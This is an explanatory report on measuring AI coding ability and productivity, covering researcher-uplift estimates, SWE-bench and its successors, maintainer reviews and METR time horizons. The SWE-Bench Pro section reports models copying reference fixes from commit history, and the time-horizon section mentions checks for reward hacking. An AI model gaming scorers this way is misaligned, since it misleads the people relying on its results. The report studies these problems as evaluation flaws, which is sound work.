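Companies also publish how much more code each engineer produces, but the gain in useful work is usually smaller. An example from METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, shows why. An engineer has an eight-hour day, in which a document takes one hour to write and a pull request takes five. AI then cuts the pull request to one hour but doesn't help with documents. METR takes the value of a day's work to be the square root of the number of documents times the number of pull requests,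 so the engineer does best by spending half the day on each.

Before AI, the engineer produced four documents and 0.8 pull requests a day. With AI, the engineer produces four of each. Pull requests have risen fivefold, but the value of the day's work has risen by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, because the number of documents didn't increase.

In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, applied the same reasoning to Anthropic's figure of eight times as much merged code per person. Kwa wanted to estimate researcher uplift, meaning the factor by which AI raises a researcher's useful output. Call it *R*. Kwa's simplest model is:

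*R* = *M*ᵝ

*M* is the factor by which code output has grown, and β is the share of working time that researchers spent on code before AI. The formula follows from the Cobb-Douglas model, a standard economic model in which output is code raised to the power β times everything else raised to the power 1 − β. If code grows by a factor of *M* and everything else stays the same, output grows by a factor of *M*ᵝ. With *M* = 8 and β = 0.5, *R* is √8, or 2.83.

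The value of β is a guess, roughly the median of what people Kwa asked found reasonable, and the uplift depends heavily on it. The uplift would be 1.9 if researchers had spent 30% of their time on code, and 4.3 if they had spent 70%.

Kwa's more surprising result concerns how far extra code can make up for a shortage of other research work, such as planning experiments and writing up results. Economists measure this with an elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 1 in the simple model. The higher σ is, the more easily code and other work can replace each other. When σ is low, more of one is of little use without more of the other, as with left and right shoes.

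Changing σ from 0.5 to 2 raises the uplift only from 2.75 to 2.91. If σ is 0.5, researchers whose coding gets faster move most of their time to other work. They could produce eight times as much code only if AI made them 23 times as fast per hour of coding, which leaves far more time for everything else. If σ is 2, they spend 83% of their time on code, so a 4.8-fold gain in speed is enough to produce the same amount.

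The close agreement is partly luck. Near σ = 1, the effect of σ on the estimate is proportional to (ln *M*)² ÷ 2 − ln *M*, which is zero when *M* is e², or about 7.4, and eight is close to that.

### What lowers the estimate

All of this assumes that a line of new code is worth as much as a line of old code. Kwa first relaxes this assumption by supposing that AI speeds up low-stakes code much more than high-stakes code. The uplift then falls to between 2.33 and 2.66. Three other problems could bring it below 2.

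AI may use more lines for the same job. In METR's trial with open-source developers in early 2025, the ten who worked both with and without AI added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it (a 95% confidence interval). Adjusting for this with a rough middle value of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold growth to 4.4-fold, and the estimate that separates low-stakes from high-stakes code to between 1.84 and 2.08.

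Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than a factor of two. Anthropic's output per person was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. AI already wrote most of the code when this increase began, so a switch from human code to wordier AI code can't explain most of it. Kwa concedes that code could become more bloated as researchers stop reading it.

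People also use AI to write code that is barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include diagramming every dependency between a project's tasks and completely reworking a project's statistics for one sanity check. METR staff call these "Cadillac tasks", meaning tasks people do only because AI has made them easy.

In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) show that for such tasks the time saved can exceed the value gained by any factor. One of them, an economist, began building personal apps when Claude could produce a working one in a single attempt. Each app would once have taken months, but the economist had built almost none before, which suggests they weren't worth much.

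This is a problem for any estimate based on the work people do now that they have AI. METR (2026) had a language model estimate how long tasks from 5,305 Claude Code transcripts would have taken without AI, and found time savings of about 1.5 to 13 times for seven staff members. Epoch AI, a research group that made a similar estimate for another coding agent, calls the result an upper bound, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently. Asking how much faster people could do their old work underestimates the gain, because it ignores the benefit of changing their plans. In METR's example of documents and pull requests, the old mix of work gives an uplift of 1.67 and the new mix gives 3, while the true gain in value is 2.24.

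Finally, the model assumes that researchers divide their time to produce the most research. But they may write more code because it has become fun, or because they misjudge how much AI helps, as the developers in METR's trial did. Kwa expects this problem to grow as the uplift increases.

After these deductions, Kwa still thinks Anthropic's researcher uplift from coding agents is probably above 2, with a central estimate of about 2.5. Others at METR disagree. Nate Rush finds an uplift of 2 plausible but thinks Kwa concludes too much from a single metric. Rush notes that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5-fold. Kwa's simple formula then gives an uplift of about 1.6.

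In April 2026, Anthropic said AI had fallen "well short" of doubling the pace of its progress. That doesn't settle the dispute, because the pace also depends on computing power. By a formula of Greenblatt's that Kwa cites, a researcher uplift of 2.83 times would make progress only 1.77 times as fast.

### Why code output still carries information

Kwa argues that code output is a better guide to uplift than the obvious alternative, a measurement of how much faster people code. Speed leaves out how people respond to it. If coding becomes eight times as fast but researchers have little use for more code, they will spend less time on it and gain less. Code output reflects both the speed and the time people choose to spend. Kwa's equations, with β at 0.5, show how much that helps:

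| Substitutability, σ | Uplift if coding speed rises 8-fold | Uplift if code output rises 8-fold | Uplift if code output rises 45-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.75 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 2.83 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 2.91 | 12.2 |

The argument is sound if people spend time on code only when the code is worth it, but that is harder to believe when code takes little effort to produce. Rush's objection therefore seems right about how confident anyone should be in Kwa's central estimate, even if the estimate is reasonable.

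The last column uses the 45-fold increase that Anthropic reported for the third quarter of 2026. The headline of TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026) presents this as a 45-fold gain in productivity. Even with no deduction for wordy or low-value code, the simple model gives an uplift of 6.7. Because 45 is far from e², the estimate now depends heavily on substitutability. The lowest estimate, 3.7, would require researchers to code about 550 times as fast per hour while spending 4% of their time coding, and Kwa dismissed a milder case as implausible. Ruling out that case raises the estimate, but more wordiness and more barely useful code would lower it, and Anthropic has published no measurement of either.

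## Tests that score a whole software fix

Measuring the unaided completion share at work is hard because somebody has to judge, for every job, whether a person's help changed the result. A benchmark avoids this problem by having the AI work alone through a fixed set of jobs, with a program marking each result. SWE-bench, the best-known such benchmark for software, uses one resolved issue in a real codebase as its unit of work. *SWE-bench* (2023) introduced it with 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects, and the best-performing model at the time, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of them.

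Earlier tests mostly scored much smaller pieces of work. HumanEval, which OpenAI released in 2021, has 164 problems. In each, the model reads the name of a Python function and a short description of what it should do, then writes the function's code. Anthropic reported that Claude 2 solved 71.2% of these problems. But the same model could fix almost nothing in a codebase that it had to search first.

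### From bug report to score

For each SWE-bench task, the agent gets the text of the issue and a copy of the whole codebase as it stood before the real fix. It hands back a patch, which is a list of lines to add and remove. A program applies the patch and runs the task's tests, which the agent hasn't seen. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two sets of them:

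- tests that fail on the old code and should pass once the patch has fixed the issue
- tests that already pass on the old code and should still pass, to show that the patch hasn't broken anything else

The agent solves the task only if every test passes. A patch that passes 19 tests out of 20 scores the same as no patch.

One of the simplest tasks comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. Django compares each new username with a pattern that allows letters, digits and a few symbols. The pattern ended in `$`, which in Python matches the end of a text but also the position just before a final line break, so a username ending in a line break got through. The issue report includes this explanation and a suggested fix, which is to end the pattern in `\Z` because it matches only at the very end. Django has one pattern for unaccented English letters and another for letters from any alphabet,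 so the human fix changed two lines.

To solve the task, an agent has to find and repair both patterns so that Django rejects names that end in a line break and still accepts the ordinary names it accepted before. An agent that repaired only one would get no credit if the hidden tests cover both.

A SWE-bench score is a simple version of the unaided completion share, *U*, that weights all tasks equally and allows no help after the agent starts. It measures what agents can do, not how they are used in practice. The brief can still contain much of the solution, such as the suggested `\Z` here. A task counts as finished if the patch passes the tests, so the score is only as reliable as those tests.

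### Faulty tests and memorised answers

OpenAI found that the original tasks could make models look worse than they were. Some tests accepted only one way of writing the fix, some issues were too vague, and some tests failed because of the computer's set-up. In 2024 the company had software developers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three people checking each one, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives the number of developers as 93. Scores on this smaller set became standard in announcements of new models. OpenAI also tracks coding ability under its Preparedness Framework, the rules it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release, so a misleading score can also affect release decisions.

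By February 2026, the top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were to blame. It picked 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests required a detail that the issue didn't mention. One set of tests loads a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that uses another name fails at once.
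- In 18.8%, the tests checked for work that the issue didn't ask for. One issue describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a pull request that fixed three.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

That makes 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark, even if the 362 tasks outside the audit have no faults. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%, partly because every task came from a fix that maintainers had merged. A merged fix shows that the problem has a solution, but the tests may still reject other correct solutions.

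Agentpedia gives Anthropic's figure for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, as 95.0%, though scores should have stalled at around 84% if the 82 faulty tasks were close to impossible. The model failed about 25 tasks in total, so it must have solved at least 57 of the 82. A strong model might infer some of the missing details from the project's conventions, and it might also have memorized them.

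The issues and fixes are public, and AI companies train their models on public code. To look for memorised answers (*contamination*), OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models for up to 15 turns about each task. All three could reproduce details of some tasks or their fixes. Given only the identifier of the username task, Gemini 3 Flash gave details of the issue and both changed lines, with exact line numbers. The tests for another Django task required a setting called `edit_only`, which the issue didn't ask for. While solving that task, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added the setting around version 4.1.

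Recall of this kind proves that a model had seen the material, but doesn't show how much that raised its score. OpenAI found evidence that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen, but didn't report the size of the effect. Memorised answers raise scores and overly strict tests lower them, so it is now hard to tell whether a result on Verified overstates or understates a model's ability. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

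### The same faults in the successor

Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI, built SWE-Bench Pro from longer and more realistic tasks. According to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the benchmark's public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages, while SWE-bench Verified has only Python tasks. Scale AI also took tasks from private codebases. It added a list of requirements to the text of each issue to make the hidden tests fairer.

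The day after OpenAI's recommendation, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported on an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks. Many of the tests hardly checked the requested feature. In one task, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address. In another, the tests preserve a bug from the original project, so an agent fails if it writes the "is not one of" comparison correctly.

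Top scores on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited the benchmark and withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter had flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Software engineers, with five assigned to each task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specify one space but whose hidden test requires two.

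OpenAI traces these faults to both benchmarks' reuse of old pull requests. Developers write tests to check their own change, often after a long discussion with colleagues, and don't design them to fairly judge every solution a stranger might submit. The faults don't cancel out in any predictable way. The engineers thought the main problem with 9.4% of the benchmark was that its tests let incomplete fixes pass, while the AI-assisted review found this in 4.1%.

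Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because some models had copied the correct fix from the project's commit history. Shi, who works at the data company Datacurve, examined runs for attempts to do this. According to AI Engineer, Claude Opus 4.6 tried in 25% of runs and Opus 4.7 in 18%. Gemini models tried in about 1%, and GPT models never did. Shi counted attempts whether or not they succeeded, so the figures don't measure how much copying raised the scores.

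Artificial Analysis switched to DeepSWE, which Datacurve had released in May. Epoch AI says people wrote its 113 tasks from scratch for 91 active projects and never added the solutions to those projects. The agents have no internet access. Each task also has a hand-written program that checks what the finished software does rather than how the agent built it. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5*, GPT-5.5 led at the benchmark's launch with 70%, sixteen points ahead of the next model.

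A score also depends on who runs the test. Artificial Analysis gave GPT-5.5, working in OpenAI's Codex agent, 31 points on SWE-Bench Pro. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* lists the same model at 58.6%. Testers can run the model in different software, limit its effort differently or select different tasks, and these choices can account for nearly half of a score.

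### Passing the tests without being ready to merge

Even perfect tests of behaviour would leave out much of what maintainers look for in a change. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared test results with a full review of the code. METR gave 18 real issues from two large open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The projects' developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours to resolve each issue, with an average of 1.3 hours. The agent's code passed the developers' tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points).

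METR's staff then read one attempt at each of 15 tasks and judged that none was ready to merge. That result is less dramatic than it sounds, because 11 of the 15 had failed the tests anyway. The useful comparison is between those 11 and the four that passed:

| Problem found in review | Attempts that failed the tests (11) | Attempts that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
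| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar faults | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems, such as code that is hard to maintain | 64% | 50% |

Four attempts are too few for precise percentages. Still, apart from the main function, the attempts that passed had nearly the same problems as those that failed, so METR could learn little about the rest of the job from the test result.

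One task was to write a function that cuts text without splitting an emoji or an accented letter. The agent's version worked and passed the developers' 26 tests, but it lacked adequate tests and documentation, and it recalculated something that the project already had a function for. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix these problems. The estimates for the four attempts that passed averaged 26 minutes, about a third of the 1.3 hours that a whole task took on average. These rough estimates suggest that the agent saved a good deal of work, although none of the four attempts was finished.

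METR suggests that agents might do better on the tests than in review because developers often train models by rewarding answers that a program can check. This training improves whatever the program checks, but it is harder to check whether documentation is clear.

### What maintainers rejected

The 2025 comparison was small, and METR's staff, not the projects' maintainers, judged the code. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) improved on both points. Four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches for 95 tasks, written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The tasks were much smaller than those in the 2025 study. The human fixes changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in the earlier study.

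The maintainers didn't know which patches an AI had written. METR told them the code had passed automatic tests and asked them to ignore any lack of new tests in the patch, which favoured the AI. It also mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so a rejection can reflect one reviewer's taste or standards that have changed since.

METR corrected for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accept a model's patches for 34% of the tasks, its corrected rate is 50%. The corrected rates averaged 24 percentage points below the models' test scores, and the uncorrected rates 35 points below. Even with the correction, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

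They gave three main reasons:

- The patch didn't resolve the issue properly, or had bugs of its own.
- It resolved the issue but broke other code in the project.
- The code was poor, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions.

The last of these is a matter of style, but the other two are real faults that the tests missed. The mix of problems varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't fix the issue. Claude Opus 4 hardly raised the share of patches that maintainers accepted, although many more of its patches fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5 passed about as many tests as the best Claude models but wrote noticeably worse code.

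The gap also matters for other measures built on test results. METR estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, falls from about 50 minutes to about 8 if maintainers judge the work. Acceptance may also be rising more slowly than test scores, by about 10 points a year. But the evidence for this nearly disappears when METR includes only models that set records at release, so it's safer to rely on the size of the gap than on its trend.

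### No chance to reply to a reviewer

METR's main caution is that the agents had one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after comments. The human patches in the study were final versions that had already been through review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of acceptable work, and it expects that better instructions could solve many of the problems. An agent that needed only a comment such as "you forgot the documentation" would still have done most of the work itself.

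The objection is strong if the question is what agents can do. It is weaker for the unaided completion share, because even a short comment counts as an intervention if it changes the result, as it did for the Base64 fix. But the same rule would lower the scores of many human contributors, whose first submissions also need changes. An unaided share of 40%, for example, is hard to judge without knowing how often experienced people get a change accepted on the first attempt. METR's 68% doesn't measure this, because it comes from human patches that had already been revised.

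### Putting the maintainer's judgment into the test

METR also warns that newer models might do better than the ones it tested. The best evidence on that comes from a benchmark that tries to score whether a maintainer would merge a patch. For *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) worked with maintainers of 36 open-source projects, who spent more than 40 hours on each of the benchmark's 150 tasks. For each task, the maintainer lists blocking criteria, which a patch must meet before they would merge it. A patch that misses any of these scores zero, and one that meets them all gets a weighted score that also depends on less important matters such as readability.

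Several of the checks address faults in the older benchmarks:

- A program runs the agent's own tests on the old, faulty code, where they should fail. If they pass, they would never have caught the bug.
- Another check limits which files the agent may change, and by how much.
- A language model can adjust the hidden tests to the names the agent chose, so a correct fix doesn't fail over something like `get_annotation`.
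- A language model also compares the code with the maintainer's written standards.

In one task, the agent had to send every warning in a program through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a longer warning, then printed the remaining lines directly. The program's output is the same either way, so no test of behaviour could detect the difference. But if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line would go to the new place. The maintainer made this a blocking fault.

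One person's list of requirements can't represent what every maintainer would accept. METR's reviewers rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged. Cognition, the company behind FrontierCode, also sells a coding agent called Devin, and its claim that FrontierCode makes 81% fewer grading errors than rival benchmarks comes from its own analysis.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) made the tasks larger in October. The average reference solution changes 89% more lines than in version 1.1. It also puts more emphasis on thoroughness. An agent told about a bug in one place should also find and fix the same bug in a related place, and the Base64 fix fell short in a similar way.

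| Benchmark | Tasks | What decides success | A leading score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 screened Python issues | Projects' own tests | 95.0%, Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) |
| SWE-Bench Pro, public part | 731 past changes in four languages | Projects' own tests | 80.3%, Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) |
| DeepSWE | 113 newly written tasks | Hand-written checks of behaviour | 70%, GPT-5.5 (May 2026) |
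| FrontierCode 2.0 | Tasks written by maintainers | Maintainers' criteria | 45.5%, Claude Opus 5.5 (October 2026) |

GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8% on FrontierCode 2.0, close behind Claude Opus 5.5, and Grok 4.7 came third with 28.6%. The share of a model's patches that a maintainer would merge is at least as high as its score, and probably somewhat higher, because a patch that meets every blocking criterion can still lose points on minor ones.

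The models in the table differ, but Claude Fable 5 can be compared across tests. In June 2026 it scored 95.0% on Verified, 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro and 29.3% on the 50 hardest tasks of the first FrontierCode. Part of that drop comes from harder problems and part from stricter judges, and nobody has measured how much each contributes.

Models have improved, as METR expected. Claude Opus 4.8 scored only 13.4% on those same 50 tasks, less than half of Fable 5's score. But even for newer models, passing the tests still isn't safe evidence that a model has finished the job. Epoch AI tried six models, including the later Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

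## Measuring how long a task an AI can finish

A SWE-bench score counts a ten-minute task the same as a two-day one, and it stops separating models once they pass nearly all of the tasks. METR's *time horizon* is instead the length of task, in skilled human time, at which a fitted curve predicts that an AI will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure and found that time horizons were doubling about every seven months. Its chart of that growth has been shared very widely, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people often post it to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. The measurements support a narrower claim about self-contained tasks, mostly in software, that a program can mark.

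### From timed tasks to a curve

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking the one shell script out of four file names, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another, after working out the rules from examples, takes 56 minutes. Speeding up a program for testing trading strategies so that it runs 30 times as fast takes eight hours. The longest task takes about 30 hours.

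METR then timed people on the tasks. For those longer than a minute, it mostly hired professionals in the relevant field, with about five years' experience on average. They had the same tools as the agents and could earn bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Only 286 of the 558 attempts at these longer tasks succeeded. For 21 tasks, METR's researchers estimated the length themselves.

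Next, each model attempted each task about eight times with no human help, using a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and passes it the results of its actions. METR marked every attempt as a pass or a fail. If a task had a graded score, METR set the pass mark at roughly human performance. For the eight-hour research tasks, for example, the pass mark was the average score people reached in seven to nine hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation now makes six attempts per task, and its staff check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which an agent gets the score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

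Finally, METR fits a curve to each model's results. One way to write it is:

*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)ᵇ)

*P* is the predicted chance of success at a task that takes a person time *t*. When *t* equals *h*, *P* is 50%, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The slope *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Plotted against the logarithm of *t*, *P* follows a logistic curve, an S shape that falls from near 100% to near zero. A computer finds the *h* and *b* that make the model's actual passes and failures most likely. Each task in a large group of similar tasks gets less weight, so that fifteen crossword puzzles don't dominate the result.

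Rearranging the formula gives the horizon for any success rate *p*:

*t* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*b*)

For 80%, the bracket is 1/4. Suppose two agents both have a 50% horizon of one hour, but the first has a slope of 1 and the second a slope of 0.5:

| Human time for the task | Success with slope 1 | Success with slope 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 94% | 79% |
| 15 minutes | 80% | 67% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
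| 4 hours | 20% | 33% |
| 16 hours | 6% | 20% |

The first agent's 80% horizon is 15 minutes and the second's is just under four minutes. The 50% figure alone would not show that the second agent fails about 20% of four-minute tasks.

The hours in a horizon are the time people need to do a task. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a 12-hour horizon may never have worked for 12 hours. Doing many short tasks doesn't lengthen the horizon either. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could do them at once. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried.

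### How fast the horizon has grown

Kwa and colleagues estimated that the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days from 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of the paper, gives 207 days. Over those six years, the horizon rose from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 to 110 minutes for its o3.

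"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" expresses more confidence in the growth rate of time horizons than in any single model's horizon. Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for AI, so an unlucky choice of tasks shifts every model's estimate in the same direction but barely changes the growth rate. Even if every estimated horizon were ten times too long, the error would be only 3.3 doublings, which would move the forecast dates by about two years.

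Some of the growth came from agents getting better at recovering from mistakes. METR's staff sorted failed runs by cause. In 12 of 31 failures, an early version of GPT-4 had kept repeating an action that didn't work. The later o1 did so in only 2 of 32, although it gave up early more often, perhaps because its failures were on harder tasks.

METR released Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks, in January 2026 (METR, 2026). It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and corrected others, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The new suite made recent progress look faster. Time-horizon estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214. Changing the tasks, with mostly the same models, therefore shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, from 165 days to 131.

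| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

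The newest estimates come from a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It puts the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months.

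| Tasks and period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Original suite, 2019 to early 2025 | 212 days | 3.3-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1, with older estimates for the earliest models | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1, models since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 update | About 3.6 months | 10-fold |

Horizons have recently grown faster than several forecasts predicted. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, expected the longest horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours, and gave only a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40. By early March, Cotra thought this forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). A working week is about 40 hours, so the year's growth has been close to the top of Cotra's range. Kwa and colleagues originally projected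 that the horizon would reach a working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. If the horizon is now 40 hours and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach a working month in mid-2027.

Equal percentage increases in time horizon may not reflect equal gains in ability, though. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops METR's assumption that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and instead estimates the relationship from the results of 26 AIs. Tasks of 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks of 30 minutes, while difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the rise from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet was within the 2-to-30-minute range, but all the growth since then has been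 above it, so the small change in difficulty within that range can't explain the fast growth of 2025 and 2026.

### Where the January suite runs out

METR tested Claude Mythos Preview during a limited period in March 2026 and could give only a lower bound for it. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* describes METR as reaching the limits of its method. In May, METR noted on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the January suite.

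To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time (its 50% point), METR needs tasks near that length. The January suite has no task longer than 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Once a model passes most of these long tasks, its 50% point could be 20 hours or 100, and the estimate depends mainly on the shape of curve METR has assumed.

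A March test by METR (2026) shows that improving a model's results can lower its measured time horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes failed very short tasks, so METR changed the results as if it had passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the best-fitting curve became steeper and reached 50% at a shorter task length. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. Other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

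A few tasks can affect the measured horizon just as much. When METR removed the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 12 hours to just over 7. Almost all of the drop came from removing five eight-hour research tasks on which the model had done extremely well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR thinks the scores are genuine.

The November update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer. This raises the upper limit of what can be measured, but paying several skilled people to spend a week or more on the same task is expensive, and many of them would fail. Most of the longest tasks will probably have to rely on estimates of human time instead of measurements, as they did in January.

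### A constant chance of failure

METR's formula describes how success falls with length without explaining why. Ord proposed an explanation based on the same compounding that makes long jobs hard to complete without correction. Suppose that an agent has a fixed chance of failing in each minute of the task, counted in human time. Then:

*P* = 0.5^(*t* ÷ *h*)

In this model, the 50% horizon is a half-life, as in radioactive decay. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. Because the model has no slope to adjust, the 50% horizon determines the 80% horizon, which should be ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5, or about 0.32, times as long.

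For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original measurements were an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to his prediction, given the noisy data, and found that his curve fitted the results for different agents about as well as METR's, with one parameter instead of two. But Kwa and colleagues put models' 80% horizons at four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, a ratio of 0.17 to 0.25, which is consistently below Ord's prediction.

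The two curves differ more on long tasks. For an agent with a one-hour horizon, METR's curve with a slope of 1 gives a 20% chance of finishing a four-hour task, and Ord's gives 6%. People clearly don't follow Ord's curve. In METR's data they succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, so Ord's curve would give them a 0.4% success rate at 12 hours, but their actual rate was still above 20%. People may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. The human results also combine people of different ability, which would flatten the curve.

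Later work found that the curves for AI agents flatten too. Gus Hamilton fitted a more general curve with a shape value that is 1 if the failure rate is constant and lower if the rate falls as the task goes on. The best models had values between 0.6 and 0.9, and people had a value of about 0.37. Evidence of this kind led Ord to abandon the constant rate.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that METR's curve doesn't settle whether an agent's failure rate is constant within a task, because the same curve can arise when some tasks are harder than others. For example, an agent might have a constant failure rate on every task, with a half-life of 30 minutes on half of them and four hours on the rest. Its 50% horizon across all tasks would be about 72 minutes and its 80% horizon about 18, a ratio of 0.26. At eight hours it would still succeed 12.5% of the time, almost entirely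 on the easier half, whereas a single half-life of 72 minutes would predict 1%. The combined results look very much like METR's, even though each task follows Ord's rule of a constant failure rate.

Repeated attempts at the same task are more informative. If every task has a constant failure rate, passing it four times in a row is as hard as passing a task four times as long once, so the horizon for four straight passes should be four times shorter than the ordinary one. Zhao cites fits in which it was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. Agents therefore repeat their own successes and failures more than Ord's model predicts. Either the failure rate rises during a task, or human time is an imprecise measure of how hard a task is for AI. Zhao's own tests, which rest on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, reject a constant rate for five leading models on the original suite, but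 the result on the January suite depends on how METR obtained the human times.

Ord's formula is still useful for rough estimates at high reliability. It puts the 99% horizon at about 1/70 of the 50% horizon, so an agent with a 12-hour horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about ten minutes. METR's curve with a slope of 1 gives seven minutes. Although the two explain failure very differently, under both of them the tasks that someone could safely hand over without checking are much shorter than the 50% horizon.

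### Whose hours the horizon counts

The people METR timed were new to the code they worked on, while most programmers work on code they know. To see how much this matters, METR had both contractors and its own maintainers fix a small set of real issues in its internal code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. The agents performed as the horizon curve predicted from the contractors' times, but worse than it predicted from the maintainers' times.

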